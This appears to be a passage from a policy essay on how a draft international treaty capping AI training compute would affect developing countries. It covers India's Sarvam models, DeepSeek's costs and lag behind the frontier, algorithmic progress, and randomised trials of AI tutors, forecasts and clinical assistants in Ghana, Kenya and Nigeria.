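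| Latam-GPT, further training of Llama 3.1 | 70 billion | 10²³ FLOP falls at 238 billion | Close to 10²³ | Approval below that point, banned above it |
| Sarvam 30B (India) | 2.4 billion | 16 trillion | 2.3 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Sarvam 105B (India) | about 10 billion | 12 trillion | about 7 × 10²³ | Needs approval |
| Falcon 180B (United Arab Emirates) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ | Banned |

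InkubaLM is so small that the unmonitored cluster could in theory repeat its training in about 12 minutes. Its makers could train a model with a thousand times as much compute and still not need approval. The same is true of many single-language models. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a new Tamil model, describes Tamil-800M and the Paramanu models, which cover five Indian languages and have at most 367 million parameters. A model with 367 million parameters would have to train on more than 4 trillion tokens to reach 10²² FLOP, and most of the world's languages have far less written text than that.

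Sarvam's models fall in the middle band. *Agaram 2.5B* gives about 4 trillion training tokens for Sarvam-1, the smallest of them, whereas *Analysis of Indic Language Capabilities in LLMs* (2025) describes a training corpus of 2 trillion. Two passes through that corpus would explain the difference, and the model would need approval under either figure.

The largest, Sarvam 105B, comes within about 30% of the banned level. Its makers could train it on roughly 17 trillion tokens instead of 12 trillion before reaching that level, but they could not double its active parameters and train it on the same amount of text. If Washington and Beijing both agreed, India could rebuild Sarvam's best model but not build the obvious successor. This case most resembles India's position on coal, because India has the engineers to go further and only the treaty would stop them.

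### Why adaptation could be harder than starting afresh

Latam-GPT is a project of Latin American institutions led by Chile's national AI centre. They continued the training of Llama 3.1, an open-weight model from Meta, on text from the region. Because the model has 70 billion parameters, they could train it on about 238 billion tokens before reaching the treaty's lower ceiling of 10²³ FLOP. The makers of SEA-LION used about 200 billion tokens on a Llama model of the same size, which is just below the ceiling. If the Latin American team trained on 300 billion, the run would use 1.26 × 10²³ FLOP and the treaty would ban it. With a base model of 50 billion parameters, the size the project first announced, they could use 333 billion tokens.

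The lower ceiling also affects rich companies' work on poorer countries' languages. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how Nvidia used machine translation to produce 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages for further training of its own models. Training an existing model once on all of that text would exceed 10²³ FLOP if the model used more than about 5.9 billion parameters per token. Nvidia could train on a selection instead, or publish the text so that others could train small models on it.

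The World Bank expects poorer countries to benefit most from adaptation, yet the treaty limits a run that adapts an old model to a tenth of the compute allowed for training a new one. Scher and colleagues set the lower limit because further training starts from everything the old model can already do, so a given amount of compute may bring it closer to danger. But training a 2024 model on a few hundred billion tokens of Spanish and Portuguese is unlikely to turn it into a superintelligence. The technical body could use its power to make exemptions to approve such projects as a class, and a poorer country negotiating over the draft would do better to ask for that than for a higher ceiling on new models.

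### What early builders keep

The treaty would make it illegal to train Falcon 180B, but nobody would have to delete it. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP as of mid-2025, all of which could stay in use. A start-up in Lagos could download DeepSeek-V3 and sell services built on it, but could not train a comparable model. OpenAI could keep selling access to models trained with far more compute than the treaty would allow a newcomer to use.

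This is grandfathering, and it follows from how the treaty works. Scher and colleagues point out that many of these models have open weights, with copies around the world that no government could recall. They also consider the models of 2025 safe enough to run. Barnett likewise leaves existing systems in use because they are not catastrophically dangerous, but warns that if developers train one that is before controls begin, governments will have to control who runs it as well as who trains it. Each year without a treaty would therefore add to the models early builders might keep, unless the new ones were so dangerous that governments had to restrict their use.

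The advantage would shrink over time, partly because owners of old models could give them only limited further training, so the models would slowly fall out of date. Latecomers would also start with better methods. Scher and colleagues expect that a model trained at the ceiling when the treaty begins could be much more capable than one trained with the same compute in 2025, because algorithms and data will have improved by then. If Sarvam used those methods for a run of 9 × 10²³ FLOP, it might match some older models that took several times as much compute. It still could not match the newest ones, whose makers would have had the same methods and far more compute.

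Latecomers also gain something from grandfathering. Llama 3.1 70B took about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, six times the ceiling, and Latam-GPT depends on it. If the treaty had required developers to destroy such models, the Latin American team would have had to start again. Under the ceiling, it could have trained a new 70-billion-parameter model on at most 2.4 trillion tokens, compared with the roughly 15 trillion Meta used, and the result would almost certainly have been worse. Poorer countries share in what the early builders keep only when the weights are open, because owners of closed models can raise the price or withdraw access.

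### Should poorer nations pay for their own models?

How much the ban would hurt India depends partly on whether national models are worth having. Amitabh Kant, the former head of the Indian government's policy institute NITI Aayog, thinks they are. Outlook Business' *Global South Must Build Its Own Multilingual AI Models, Says Amitabh Kant* (2026) reports his speech at the AI summit in India. He claimed that India supplies nearly 33% of the data that global companies use to refine their language models, and warned that the companies could sell the improved models back at high prices. He thinks countries that contribute so much should build models from their own data and for their own needs. He also fears that systems made for a few dominant languages would leave out large populations.

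The 33% figure is hard to check, because companies rarely publish where such data come from. Even if it is right, it is a better argument for payment or a lower price than for building a model. Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, asked at the same summit for prices that reflect what people in poorer countries can afford, since a ChatGPT subscription costs around $20 a month. Such prices would address Kant's worry at little public expense, if the companies agreed.

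Kant's point about language is stronger. Nvidia's work shows that a foreign company will sometimes serve Indian languages well, but India is a far larger market than the speakers of a small African language. Even so, the treaty leaves most models for small languages alone. His argument conflicts with the treaty mainly over large general models such as Sarvam 105B. The best reason for India to build these is control, since a foreign supplier cannot withdraw a model that India owns.

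Grigorian (2026), however, argues in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* that high public debt leaves governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies, and that they often measure the full budgetary cost badly. The cost of India's offer of a tax holiday until 2047 to foreign cloud companies, for example, is easy to overlook because it involves no direct payment. Grigorian, who writes for the Center for Global Development, a research institute in Washington, would rather governments improved governance and helped businesses use existing AI. Sirimanne and Tesfachew, in *How developing countries can make the most of AI*, also advise deploying existing frontier models, and note that wages and debt service take up to 80% of public spending in many developing economies.

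Some of the enthusiasm for national models also comes from Nvidia, which profits by selling the chips. ICTworks' *Sovereign AI*, a polemic against national models, points out that their loudest advocate is Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, who told governments in 2024 that a national language model is "not that costly". Even so, for a single model his claim is closer to the truth than his critics allow. The largest run that the treaty allows, 10²⁴ FLOP, takes about 560,000 hours on one H100 at half its peak speed. If a chip rents for $2.50 an hour, that costs about $1.4 million. Salaries, data and failed attempts could multiply that several times, and India could still afford it easily.

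The fiscal objection is much stronger against national data centres, subsidies for chip plants and attempts to keep up with a frontier that moves every few months. The treaty would forbid all countries from making such attempts, which would save money for any government that would have tried and failed. But it would also stop India from spending a few million dollars on a model slightly above the ceiling, a reasonable purchase for a country of its size.

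For a heavily indebted low-income country, Grigorian is more convincing than Kant. Such a country can get most of what it needs by adopting and adapting models, so it loses little if a treaty rules out a large national model, which it should not buy anyway. India can afford such a model and has better reasons to want one, so its complaint about lost production deserves a proper answer.

### How the limits would end

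The draft treaty has no end date. Scher and colleagues say the halt could last decades. Their suggested conditions for lifting it include several years of success in making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people give them, and wide agreement that the methods would work on superintelligence. In practice the United States and China would decide when to lift it. A member that wanted to leave earlier would have to cite extraordinary events and give 12 months' notice. It would also have to hand over or disable every cluster above the 16-chip limit, including any that its hospitals and banks used to run ordinary models. A poorer country that had come to depend on those chips would find it very hard to leave.

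Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed earlier weapons and environmental treaties and found that none sets specific criteria for ending the whole treaty. Most deal with withdrawal by a single state. He recommends that an AI agreement run for five years while a new organisation works out the conditions for relaxing it. If the members could not then agree on those conditions, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A member could withdraw because of extraordinary events with four months' notice, which is about how long the fastest-built frontier data centre so far took to construct.

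Poorer nations would lose much less under Finke's version if the limits turned out to be unnecessary, since they would wait at most seven years for better models. His version also gives the members as a whole a say over the conditions, though he allows for a variant in which only some of them decide. But the limits would be more likely to end too soon. As he acknowledges, reaching a fixed date is easy to verify but is little evidence that AI has become safer, and companies could spend the last year preparing to race again.

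Governments might also lower the ceiling before they raised it. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year, and he concludes that governments would have to lower the threshold if dangerous models became possible beneath it. The research limits are meant to prevent such progress. If they failed and progress continued at even the slowest of those rates, keeping the same level of ability out of reach would mean lowering the ceiling from 10²⁴ FLOP to below 4 × 10²² within three years. Training Sarvam-1, a model with 2 billion parameters, would then exceed the ceiling.

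When the limits relaxed, the countries that still had big data centres and experienced engineers could start again first. Finke expects the ceiling to rise in steps, which would help a country such as India more than a sudden end would. At the same rent, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would cost about $14 million, which an Indian company could afford, and no American or Chinese rival could do a larger run while that step lasted.

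## DeepSeek and the falling cost of catching up

The draft treaty would stop Indian companies at a level that a Chinese company, DeepSeek, passed in 2024. China is the strongest counterexample to the idea that poorer nations stand to lose only access to AI. It counts as a developing country under the UN climate convention, yet its companies build models close to the frontier. It is also still an upper-middle-income country. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026) lists the six countries that rose to a higher income class in July 2026, and China is not one of them. But it is close to the high-income class, which began just above $13,935 in 2024, when China's income per head was about $13,660.

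By 2025, China had shown that it could build frontier AI itself, not only buy it from others. It is unclear how much of China's progress other poorer nations could repeat, and how soon.

### From V3 to V4

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the rule of six operations per active parameter per token, that took:

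6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³ ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP

According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China with slower links between chips. Its engineers did much of the arithmetic in the faster 8-bit format and arranged the work so that chips exchanged data while they were calculating. The full training took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) points out that Meta had used 30.84 million chip-hours on better chips to train the largest version of Llama 3.1, which performed about as well as V3 or worse.

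*What went into training DeepSeek R1* (2025), by the research institute Epoch AI, found no evidence that DeepSeek had hidden its true costs, as many people suspected. Epoch calculated that the reported chip-hours were, if anything, high for a model of this design. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used a general formula to predict about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the reported figure.

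R1, which is V3 with further training in reasoning, followed on 20 January 2025. DeepSeek had the model attempt each question many times, scored the attempts, and adjusted the weights to make the better ones more likely. On published benchmarks R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, the first major reasoning model, which OpenAI had previewed four months before. Epoch estimates R1's total training compute at about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP and guesses that o1 took ten times as much.

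In April 2026 DeepSeek released preview versions of two V4 models. The larger, V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token and was trained on 33 trillion tokens, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). Its training took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, three times as much as V3's and nearly ten times the draft treaty's ceiling. V4-Flash, the smaller model, took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter less than V3. Yet in DeepSeek's own tests the basic version of V4-Flash beat that of V3.2, an improved V3, on most benchmarks, because improvements in methods and data in the sixteen months after V3's release had more than made up for the smaller amount of compute.

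### What $5.6 million leaves out

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, and many people took this for the cost of building DeepSeek. The figure is 2.788 million chip-hours multiplied by an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour. According to the V3 report, the figure excludes earlier research and test runs. It also excludes salaries, data and the price of the chips. A cluster of 2,048 H100s would cost about $64 million at 2025 prices.

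The test runs may well have cost more than the final one. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, about 10% of it on the final training of the models it released. If DeepSeek's ratio was the same, the computing behind V3 cost about $56 million. A follower might need fewer experiments, because it can copy what has worked for others. Epoch looked for this saving in the accounts of two other Chinese developers and found signs of it at MiniMax but not at Z.ai.

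Epoch estimated that the extra training for R1 cost about $1 million in chip time. DeepSeek later gave a figure of $294,000. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* notes that this figure also leaves out the cost of V3, and reports outside estimates for V3 ranging from tens of millions of dollars to several hundred million. Many governments and large companies could afford even the highest estimate, so money alone doesn't explain why so few countries have a company like DeepSeek.

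### Capital, engineers and chips

DeepSeek grew out of High-Flyer, a Chinese hedge fund that used machine learning to trade shares. The fund's founder, Liang Wenfeng, could pay for research without promising investors a product. High-Flyer had also bought about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips before October 2022, when the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China. ChatGPT came out the next month, and *Beyond DeepSeek*, by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, describes the two events as a double shock that sent Chinese laboratories scrambling to build their own models.

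Nvidia designed the H800 to comply with those restrictions and could sell it in China until Washington tightened them a year later. *DeepSeek Debates*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, attributes DeepSeek's large cluster to this delay. Liang has complained that his problem was the chip bans, never money. China is now trying to replace Nvidia's chips with domestic ones. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes further training of the V4 models on Huawei's Ascend chips, a much smaller job than training them from scratch.

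Liang hired mostly from Chinese universities and paid well. Junior researchers at DeepSeek earn $100,000 to $200,000 a year, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic pay their equivalents about twice as much, even after adjusting for living costs. Most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there, but China trains enough engineers to staff several leading laboratories even if it lost those researchers.

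### How far behind is China?

DeepSeek estimates that V4-Pro trails the frontier by about 3 to 6 months. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), an American government body, tested the model and put the gap at 8 months. CAISI (2026) used some tests that DeepSeek had not reported, including two with private questions, and V4-Pro did worse on these. It solved 74% of problems on a well-known public test of software engineering, against 81% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private test of the same skill, the scores were 44% and 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, even unintentionally, and *How far behind are open models* suggests that such tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

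The US government has an interest in finding that China is behind, but CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results and reproduced one of DeepSeek's published scores. Its figure also fits Epoch AI's longer record. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of 7 months since 2023, with the gap ranging from 4 to 14 months.

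Most leading open-weight models are now Chinese, so estimates of the open-weight lag, several of them from Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, measure nearly the same thing:

| Published | What was compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Open and closed models, general index | about 3 months |
| 1 May 2026 | DeepSeek V4-Pro and the American frontier | about 8 months |
| 29 May 2026 | Open and closed models since January, general index | 4 months |
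| September 2026 | Open and closed models, reasoning about furniture assembly | about 7 months |
| October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber skills | 6–7 months |

The lag also varies with each release. On 16 July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026), by the blogger scaling01, reports that K3 beat GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that ten weeks before the announcement, Amodei had put China 6 to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber skills. Epoch's October figure, which is based on a model from Z.ai, suggests that he was about right about those skills.

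### Could India, Brazil or Nigeria do the same?

A country's income class is a weak predictor of whether it could follow China. Brazil is in the same World Bank class as China and has no company like DeepSeek, while India, one class lower, has come closer to having one.

India's largest model trained from scratch, Sarvam 105B, took about 7 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a fifth of what V3 took. Sarvam had enough chips to train a bigger one, since the Indian government's AI programme had allotted it 4,096 H100s, twice as many chips as DeepSeek used for V3. Indian companies can also legally buy advanced Nvidia chips that the US government bars from sale to China. India has conglomerates far richer than High-Flyer, so it mainly lacks people who have already trained very large models, and many of those who could learn to do so leave for the United States. An Indian company could probably train something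 like V3 within a year or two if it committed the money and kept its engineers, but staying 4 to 8 months behind the frontier year after year would be much harder.

Brazil could afford to attempt what DeepSeek did. In 2024 its government announced a plan to spend 23 billion reais, about $4 billion, on AI by 2028. But Brazilian developers have mostly adapted foreign models to Portuguese, and Brazil has fewer AI specialists than India. It would have to train or attract a few hundred of them before it could get similar results for its money.

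Nigeria is much further from training a model like DeepSeek's. Its national model, N-ATLaS, is a small Llama model that a local company trained further in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian English. Electricity is a smaller obstacle than it seems, because a cluster like DeepSeek's draws about 3 megawatts, which a private gas generator could supply. It would be harder to keep thousands of chips working together for two months and to persuade engineers who can do that to live in Lagos on a local salary.

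Switzerland's experience is a warning to all three that a country can match DeepSeek's compute without matching its model. Swiss public institutions trained Apertus, a 70-billion-parameter model, on about 15 trillion tokens, using 4,096 chips and around 6 million chip-hours, according to *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026). That is about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, nearly twice as much as V3, but Apertus scores well below V3 on most tests. One reason is that the Swiss team trained only on data it could document and lawfully use. It also chose a simpler design that uses every parameter for every token.

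Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States and China both stopped, the next developer would catch up with them in perhaps a couple of years. The most likely candidates are in rich countries such as France and South Korea. Apart from China, India is the only poorer nation that might plausibly be next.

### The arithmetic of later entry

A country that can't reach today's frontier now may be able to reach the same level later, once better methods have made it cheaper. If the compute needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor r each year, the time it takes to fall by a factor of N is:

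years = log N ÷ log r

For a 100-fold fall, this gives 4.2 years if r is 3 and 2.6 years if r is 6.

At half an H100's peak speed and a rent of $2.50 an hour, the final training run for a model using 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the scale of the largest runs of 2025, would cost about $700 million. If the compute needed to match that model fell 100-fold, the run would take 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, about half of what V4-Pro took, and cost $7 million. Experiments might raise the total to $70 million, which even Nigeria's government could afford.

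Chips also improve. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the yearly growth in computation per dollar at about 1.3-fold. Combined with threefold yearly progress in algorithms, this cuts the cost of a fixed capability 3.9-fold a year, so a 100-fold fall takes 3.4 years.

All of this depends on r, which nobody knows well. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places 179 models on a single capability scale using their scores on 38 benchmarks. It then estimates how much capability extra compute buys by comparing large and small models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama, where the models share data and methods. It attributes any further improvement at the frontier to better algorithms and data. Its central estimate of r is 6, meaning that the compute needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, but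 the plausible range runs from 1 (no progress at all) to 50, largely because the three Llama generations gave very different results. A second method, which follows the most efficient models instead of the most capable, gave 9, with a range of 3 to 40. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found a much slower fall in image recognition, 44-fold over the seven years from 2012.

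| Yearly fall in compute needed | Years to a 10-fold fall | Years to a 100-fold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 1.7-fold (image recognition, 2012–2019) | 4.4 | 8.9 |
| 3-fold | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| 6-fold | 1.3 | 2.6 |
| 9-fold | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| 50-fold | 0.6 | 1.2 |

Latecomers should probably plan on the slower rates. Ho and colleagues warn that progress may be faster for very large training runs than for small ones, and poorer countries can afford only small ones. The estimates also assume that the latecomer knows the best methods. DeepSeek publishes many of its methods in detail, but the leading American companies keep most of theirs secret, though others often work them out. Epoch notes that a small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release.

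Followers can also train on the answers of a stronger model, which people loosely call distillation. DeepSeek trained an open model from Alibaba on R1's answers. The resulting 32-billion-parameter model scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for R1. Epoch guesses that distillation can reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of tasks. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of training on Claude's answers. A country that catches up this way produces its own model, but it needs access to someone else's to do it.

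### What a pause or a halt would change

A pause of a year or two would barely affect later entry. If governments paused only the largest training runs and research on algorithms continued, the compute needed to match the existing frontier would fall 9-fold in two years at the slower of the two main rates and 36-fold at the faster, so latecomers would gain on the leaders. If research stopped too, latecomers would be delayed by about the length of the pause. With a two-year pause, India or Brazil might reach the present frontier in six years instead of four.

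A long halt is different if it stops research on algorithms, because the compute needed would stay the same and only cheaper chips would lower the cost. If chips made computing 1.3 times cheaper each year, a 100-fold fall in cost would take almost 18 years. The draft treaty also restricts research on better AI chips, which would mostly prevent that fall, and its ceiling would forbid the training run whatever it cost.

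If governments capped training runs at 10²⁴ FLOP without limiting research, the compute needed to match the model in the example would have to fall 500-fold before anyone could legally train its equal. That would take 5.7 years at the threefold rate and 3.5 at the sixfold rate. Latecomers could then build it, but so could everyone else, and developers with the best methods could build something more dangerous. Barnett concludes that governments would need some limits on research to restrain AI for more than a few months. A halt of decades therefore can't easily leave later entry open, because the progress that Nigeria would need to enter would also defeat the halt.

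If governments had agreed on such a halt at the end of 2022, a few weeks after ChatGPT appeared, China would have lost an industry. Most observers would have said at the time that it was giving up nothing it could do, since DeepSeek did not yet exist. India may be in a similar position now, so its claim that a halt would take away a chance to produce AI can't rest only on what its companies have already built. The claim is weaker for countries without engineers, capital or chips, because algorithmic progress supplies none of these.

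### Catching up with a moving frontier

Each year a given capability gets cheaper for followers to reach, but without restraint the leaders apply the same improvements to much larger training runs. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai together, according to Epoch, which doubts that copying, distillation and clever engineering can fully close a tenfold gap. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. If China, with all its advantages, has stayed about seven months behind for three years, a country that starts later with less should expect to stay further behind.

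Whether the relative gap matters depends on the use. A hospital in Recife needs only a model good enough to summarise its records, whether or not a better one exists in California. But for a bank defending itself against hackers who use the newest models, seven months is a long time to be behind. Followers' models have improved a great deal even though the lag has not closed. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) claims that nobody used R1 for economically valuable work, which is surely an exaggeration, but that the open models of mid-2026 can do many of the coding tasks that made Anthropic rich.

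The relative gap also matters for anyone who hopes to make money from building models. A coal plant built thirty years after Britain's still sells its electricity at the going price, but a general model that arrives four years late competes with newer ones that anyone can download free. By the time Nigeria could train the equivalent of today's frontier model for $7 million, few customers would pay for it. The government might still want one for its own ministries, because it would control the model and Nigerian engineers would learn from building it.

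## Tutors, forecasts and clinics: what access to AI has delivered

Most of what poorer nations gain from AI in the near future will come from tools that foreigners make or that local developers adapt. Randomised trials are better evidence for these tools than the many success stories their supporters tell. Researchers decide by lottery who gets the tool, so a large difference afterwards between those who got it and those who didn't is probably due to the tool. Poorer countries have had few such trials, and the tools' makers ran or helped to run several of the best known.

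### A mathematics tutor in Ghana

Rori is a free mathematics tutor on WhatsApp. It offers more than 500 short lessons, each with an explanation and practice questions. Pupils who get stuck receive a hint and then a worked solution. Language models interpret what pupils type.

Henkel, Horne-Robinson and colleagues (2024), in *Effective and Scalable Math Support*, tested the AI math tutor Rori in 11 Ghanaian schools belonging to Rising Academies, the network that created it. The researchers randomly chose five schools where pupils would use Rori for two half-hour sessions a week during study hall. The other six schools carried on as before. All the pupils took the same 35-question test in February and August 2023. The average score rose from 20.2 to 22.3 in the comparison schools and from 20.3 to 25.4 in the Rori schools, which therefore improved by three more questions.

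That is an effect of 0.36 standard deviations, the usual measure in education research of a gain relative to the spread of pupils' scores. It would move a pupil from the middle of a group of 100 past about 14 others. Henkel and colleagues estimate that each additional pupil costs about $5 a year. At that price, the $70 million that Nigeria might one day spend to match a 2025 frontier model could buy a year of Rori for 14 million pupils, before any set-up costs.

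Most of the trial's several weaknesses could make Rori look better than it is. The lottery assigned whole schools, but the statistical test treated the 477 pupils as independent. Pupils in one school share teachers and timetables, so 11 schools provide much less evidence than 477 separate pupils would. If a tenth of the variation in gains came from differences between schools, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% in the published test. Absences are another problem. Of the 637 pupils who took the first test, 30% of those in the Rori schools and 20% of those in the other schools missed the second, and the absentees had started with lower scores. Henkel and colleagues compare gains instead of final scores, which helps only if the absent pupils would have gained as much as the others.

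The Rori pupils also got an extra hour of mathematics a week, and the trial did not test how much they would have learned from an hour with a good workbook. Teaching at the Right Level, which groups children by what they already know and needs no AI, raised scores by 0.28 standard deviations in India. The trial may also have missed some of Rori's effect, because some older pupils had perfect scores at the start and could not show any improvement. Rori probably helps, though by less than 0.36 standard deviations, and even half that effect would be cheap at $5.

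### Forecasts for farmers and messages for mothers

In the Indian state of Telangana, researchers gave smallholders monsoon forecasts that the World Bank describes as AI-generated. Farmers have to buy seed and fertiliser before they know how the rains will turn out, so a forecast can help them decide whether to spend more or save their money. Some farmers increased their spending by as much as a third, and others saved up to $560 each. Both figures are the highest for particular groups of farmers, and higher spending does not guarantee higher profit. The bank's economists put the benefits at more than half those of large irrigation schemes. One forecast can serve every farmer in a district, so the cost per farmer is small. Training an AI weather model takes a lot of computing, but a meteorological office may be able to run the finished model on a laptop.

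Google's Flood Hub has spread further than the Telangana forecasts. It predicts extreme river levels without the long river-gauge records that older methods need. According to the World Bank, 80 countries now get free flood forecasts of about the quality available in Europe.

PROMPTS, a text-message service from the non-profit Jacaranda Health, answers questions from pregnant women and new mothers in Kenya. In a randomised trial across 40 health facilities, women with access to it learned more and sought care more often for themselves and their children. The World Bank takes this result from Jacaranda's own account. Knowledge and clinic visits are steps towards better health, but whether mothers and babies survive also depends on the care the clinic can provide.

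Evidence on health is scarce. In March 2026 researchers screened more than 280,000 papers and found nearly 10,000 studies of AI in health care, according to the World Bank. Only 57 tested a tool for front-line care with real patients and staff in places with few resources, and only 17 of those measured its effect on patients' health or on the quality, quantity or cost of care. In one of the better results, AI that reads images of the eye let clinics in Bangladesh screen nearly 40% more patients a day for a complication of diabetes. Elsewhere, a similar tool rejected more than a fifth of the pictures that nurses took because the lighting in their clinics differed from that in its training images.

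There was also a clear failure in Bangladesh. The government and the charity GiveDirectly tried to use mobile-phone records to identify the poorest fifth of households for cash payments. The World Bank reports that this method found 32% of the poor households, whereas a survey of people's possessions found 52%. Picking households at random would have found 21%. Some poor families had no phone, and for the others, phone use was a poor predictor of income.

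### General chatbots in classrooms, shops and clinics

Researchers have also tested general models, the kind that advocates of restraint worry about. The World Bank reports a synthesis of six studies of AI tutoring in five countries, some of which tested general chatbots and others purpose-built tutors. On average, 30 sessions raised scores by 0.12 standard deviations, a third of the effect found in Ghana. The bank's economists warn that even this estimate may be too high, because researchers tend to publish their successes.

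The Nigerian results are among the best in the synthesis. Secondary-school pupils used Microsoft's Copilot, which then ran on OpenAI's GPT-4, in after-school sessions with teachers present. Relative to other pupils, their overall scores in the study rose by 0.31 standard deviations and their marks in the ordinary third-term examination by 0.21. The examination result is more persuasive because the examination was not designed around the programme.

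In Türkiye, pupils who practised with a chatbot did better while they had it. When researchers took it away and set an examination, pupils who had used a plain chatbot scored 0.09 standard deviations below those who had never had one, apparently because they had let it do the work. The gap was only 0.05 for pupils whose chatbot had safeguards against this.

Advice to small businesses in Kenya had similarly mixed results. Owners could ask an assistant on WhatsApp, which also ran on GPT-4, about stock, customers and marketing. According to the World Bank, the assistant improved performance at businesses already doing well and worsened it at weaker ones. An average across all owners would have hidden this harm to those who most needed help. Stronger owners pressed for advice that fitted their business, while weaker ones tended to follow generic suggestions even when these did not suit them.

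The largest test in clinics also took place in Kenya. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, gave some of its clinicians an assistant based on an OpenAI model that flags possible mistakes during a visit. In 2025 Penda and OpenAI, which both had an interest in a good result, reported on nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had the assistant. Patients were about equally likely to say they had recovered whether or not their clinician had it. But most patients in primary care recover anyway, so a study would need a great many of them to detect a difference.

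### Which benefits need better AI?

A halt on more capable general AI would affect these tools differently, depending on what kind of AI they use.

| Tool | AI it needs | If developers stopped training more capable general models |
|---|---|---|
| Monsoon and flood forecasts | Narrow | Unaffected |
| Screening for eye disease | Narrow | Unaffected |
| Rori, PROMPTS | Purpose-built services that use existing language models | Keep working, and makers can still improve them |
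| Tutoring with Copilot, business advice, Penda's assistant | An existing general model | Keep working at about the present quality |
| A medical adviser safe enough to use where no clinician can check it | Probably a more capable general model | Delayed or lost |
| Robots that can do most farm and factory work | A more capable model, and better machines | Delayed or lost |
| Medicines that AI discovers by running most of the research itself | A more capable general model | Delayed or lost |

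Only the last three would be lost if restraint left present systems in use. According to the World Bank, the AI that governments in low- and lower-middle-income countries buy for internal work is overwhelmingly predictive, meaning that it forecasts or assigns scores. Those governments would therefore notice little change in their offices at first. Their contracts do not show how many officials use free chatbots at work.

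The failures in these trials also had causes that a more capable model might not remove. The Turkish researchers reduced the harm to pupils by redesigning the tutor without changing the model. A Kenyan developer could make a business assistant ask about the shop before giving advice. Better lighting, or training on the clinics' own pictures, would help prevent eye images from being rejected. Restraint would allow all of this unless it also restricted adapting existing models, as the draft treaty's ceiling on further training might.

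Today's models also have a good deal of unused ability. Most of the trials of general chatbots used GPT-4 or similar models, and the best models of 2026 are far more capable. Even if companies trained nothing better for several years, Nigerian schools could still move from the Copilot used in the trial to a much stronger chatbot.

However, the table cannot show that the third kind of benefit is small, because researchers can only run trials of AI that already exists. Benefits also move out of the third kind as new models are released. If governments had stopped the training of more capable models at the end of 2022, the monsoon forecasts and probably Rori would still have been available, but the Nigerian tutoring, the Kenyan business assistant and Penda's assistant all depended on models that came out later. A tutor as capable as GPT-4 belonged to the third kind at that time, but within two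 years it was an ordinary product with measured benefits for Nigerian pupils.

Indermit Gill, the World Bank's chief economist, says that developing economies "do not need large models or big data centers" to benefit from AI. He is right that they don't need to build them, but the World Bank notes that developers usually make small models by adapting large ones, so the small tools he recommends usually depend on somebody having trained a large model first.

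### Electricity, phones, language and price

In April 2025, 0.7% of internet users in low-income countries used ChatGPT, compared with 5.8% in upper-middle-income countries. These shares understate the gap between rich and poor because they leave out everyone who is offline. Only about one person in four in low-income countries used the internet in 2022, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026), so perhaps two people in a thousand there used ChatGPT. The upper-middle-income figure also understates the use of AI, because most Chinese users choose other chatbots.

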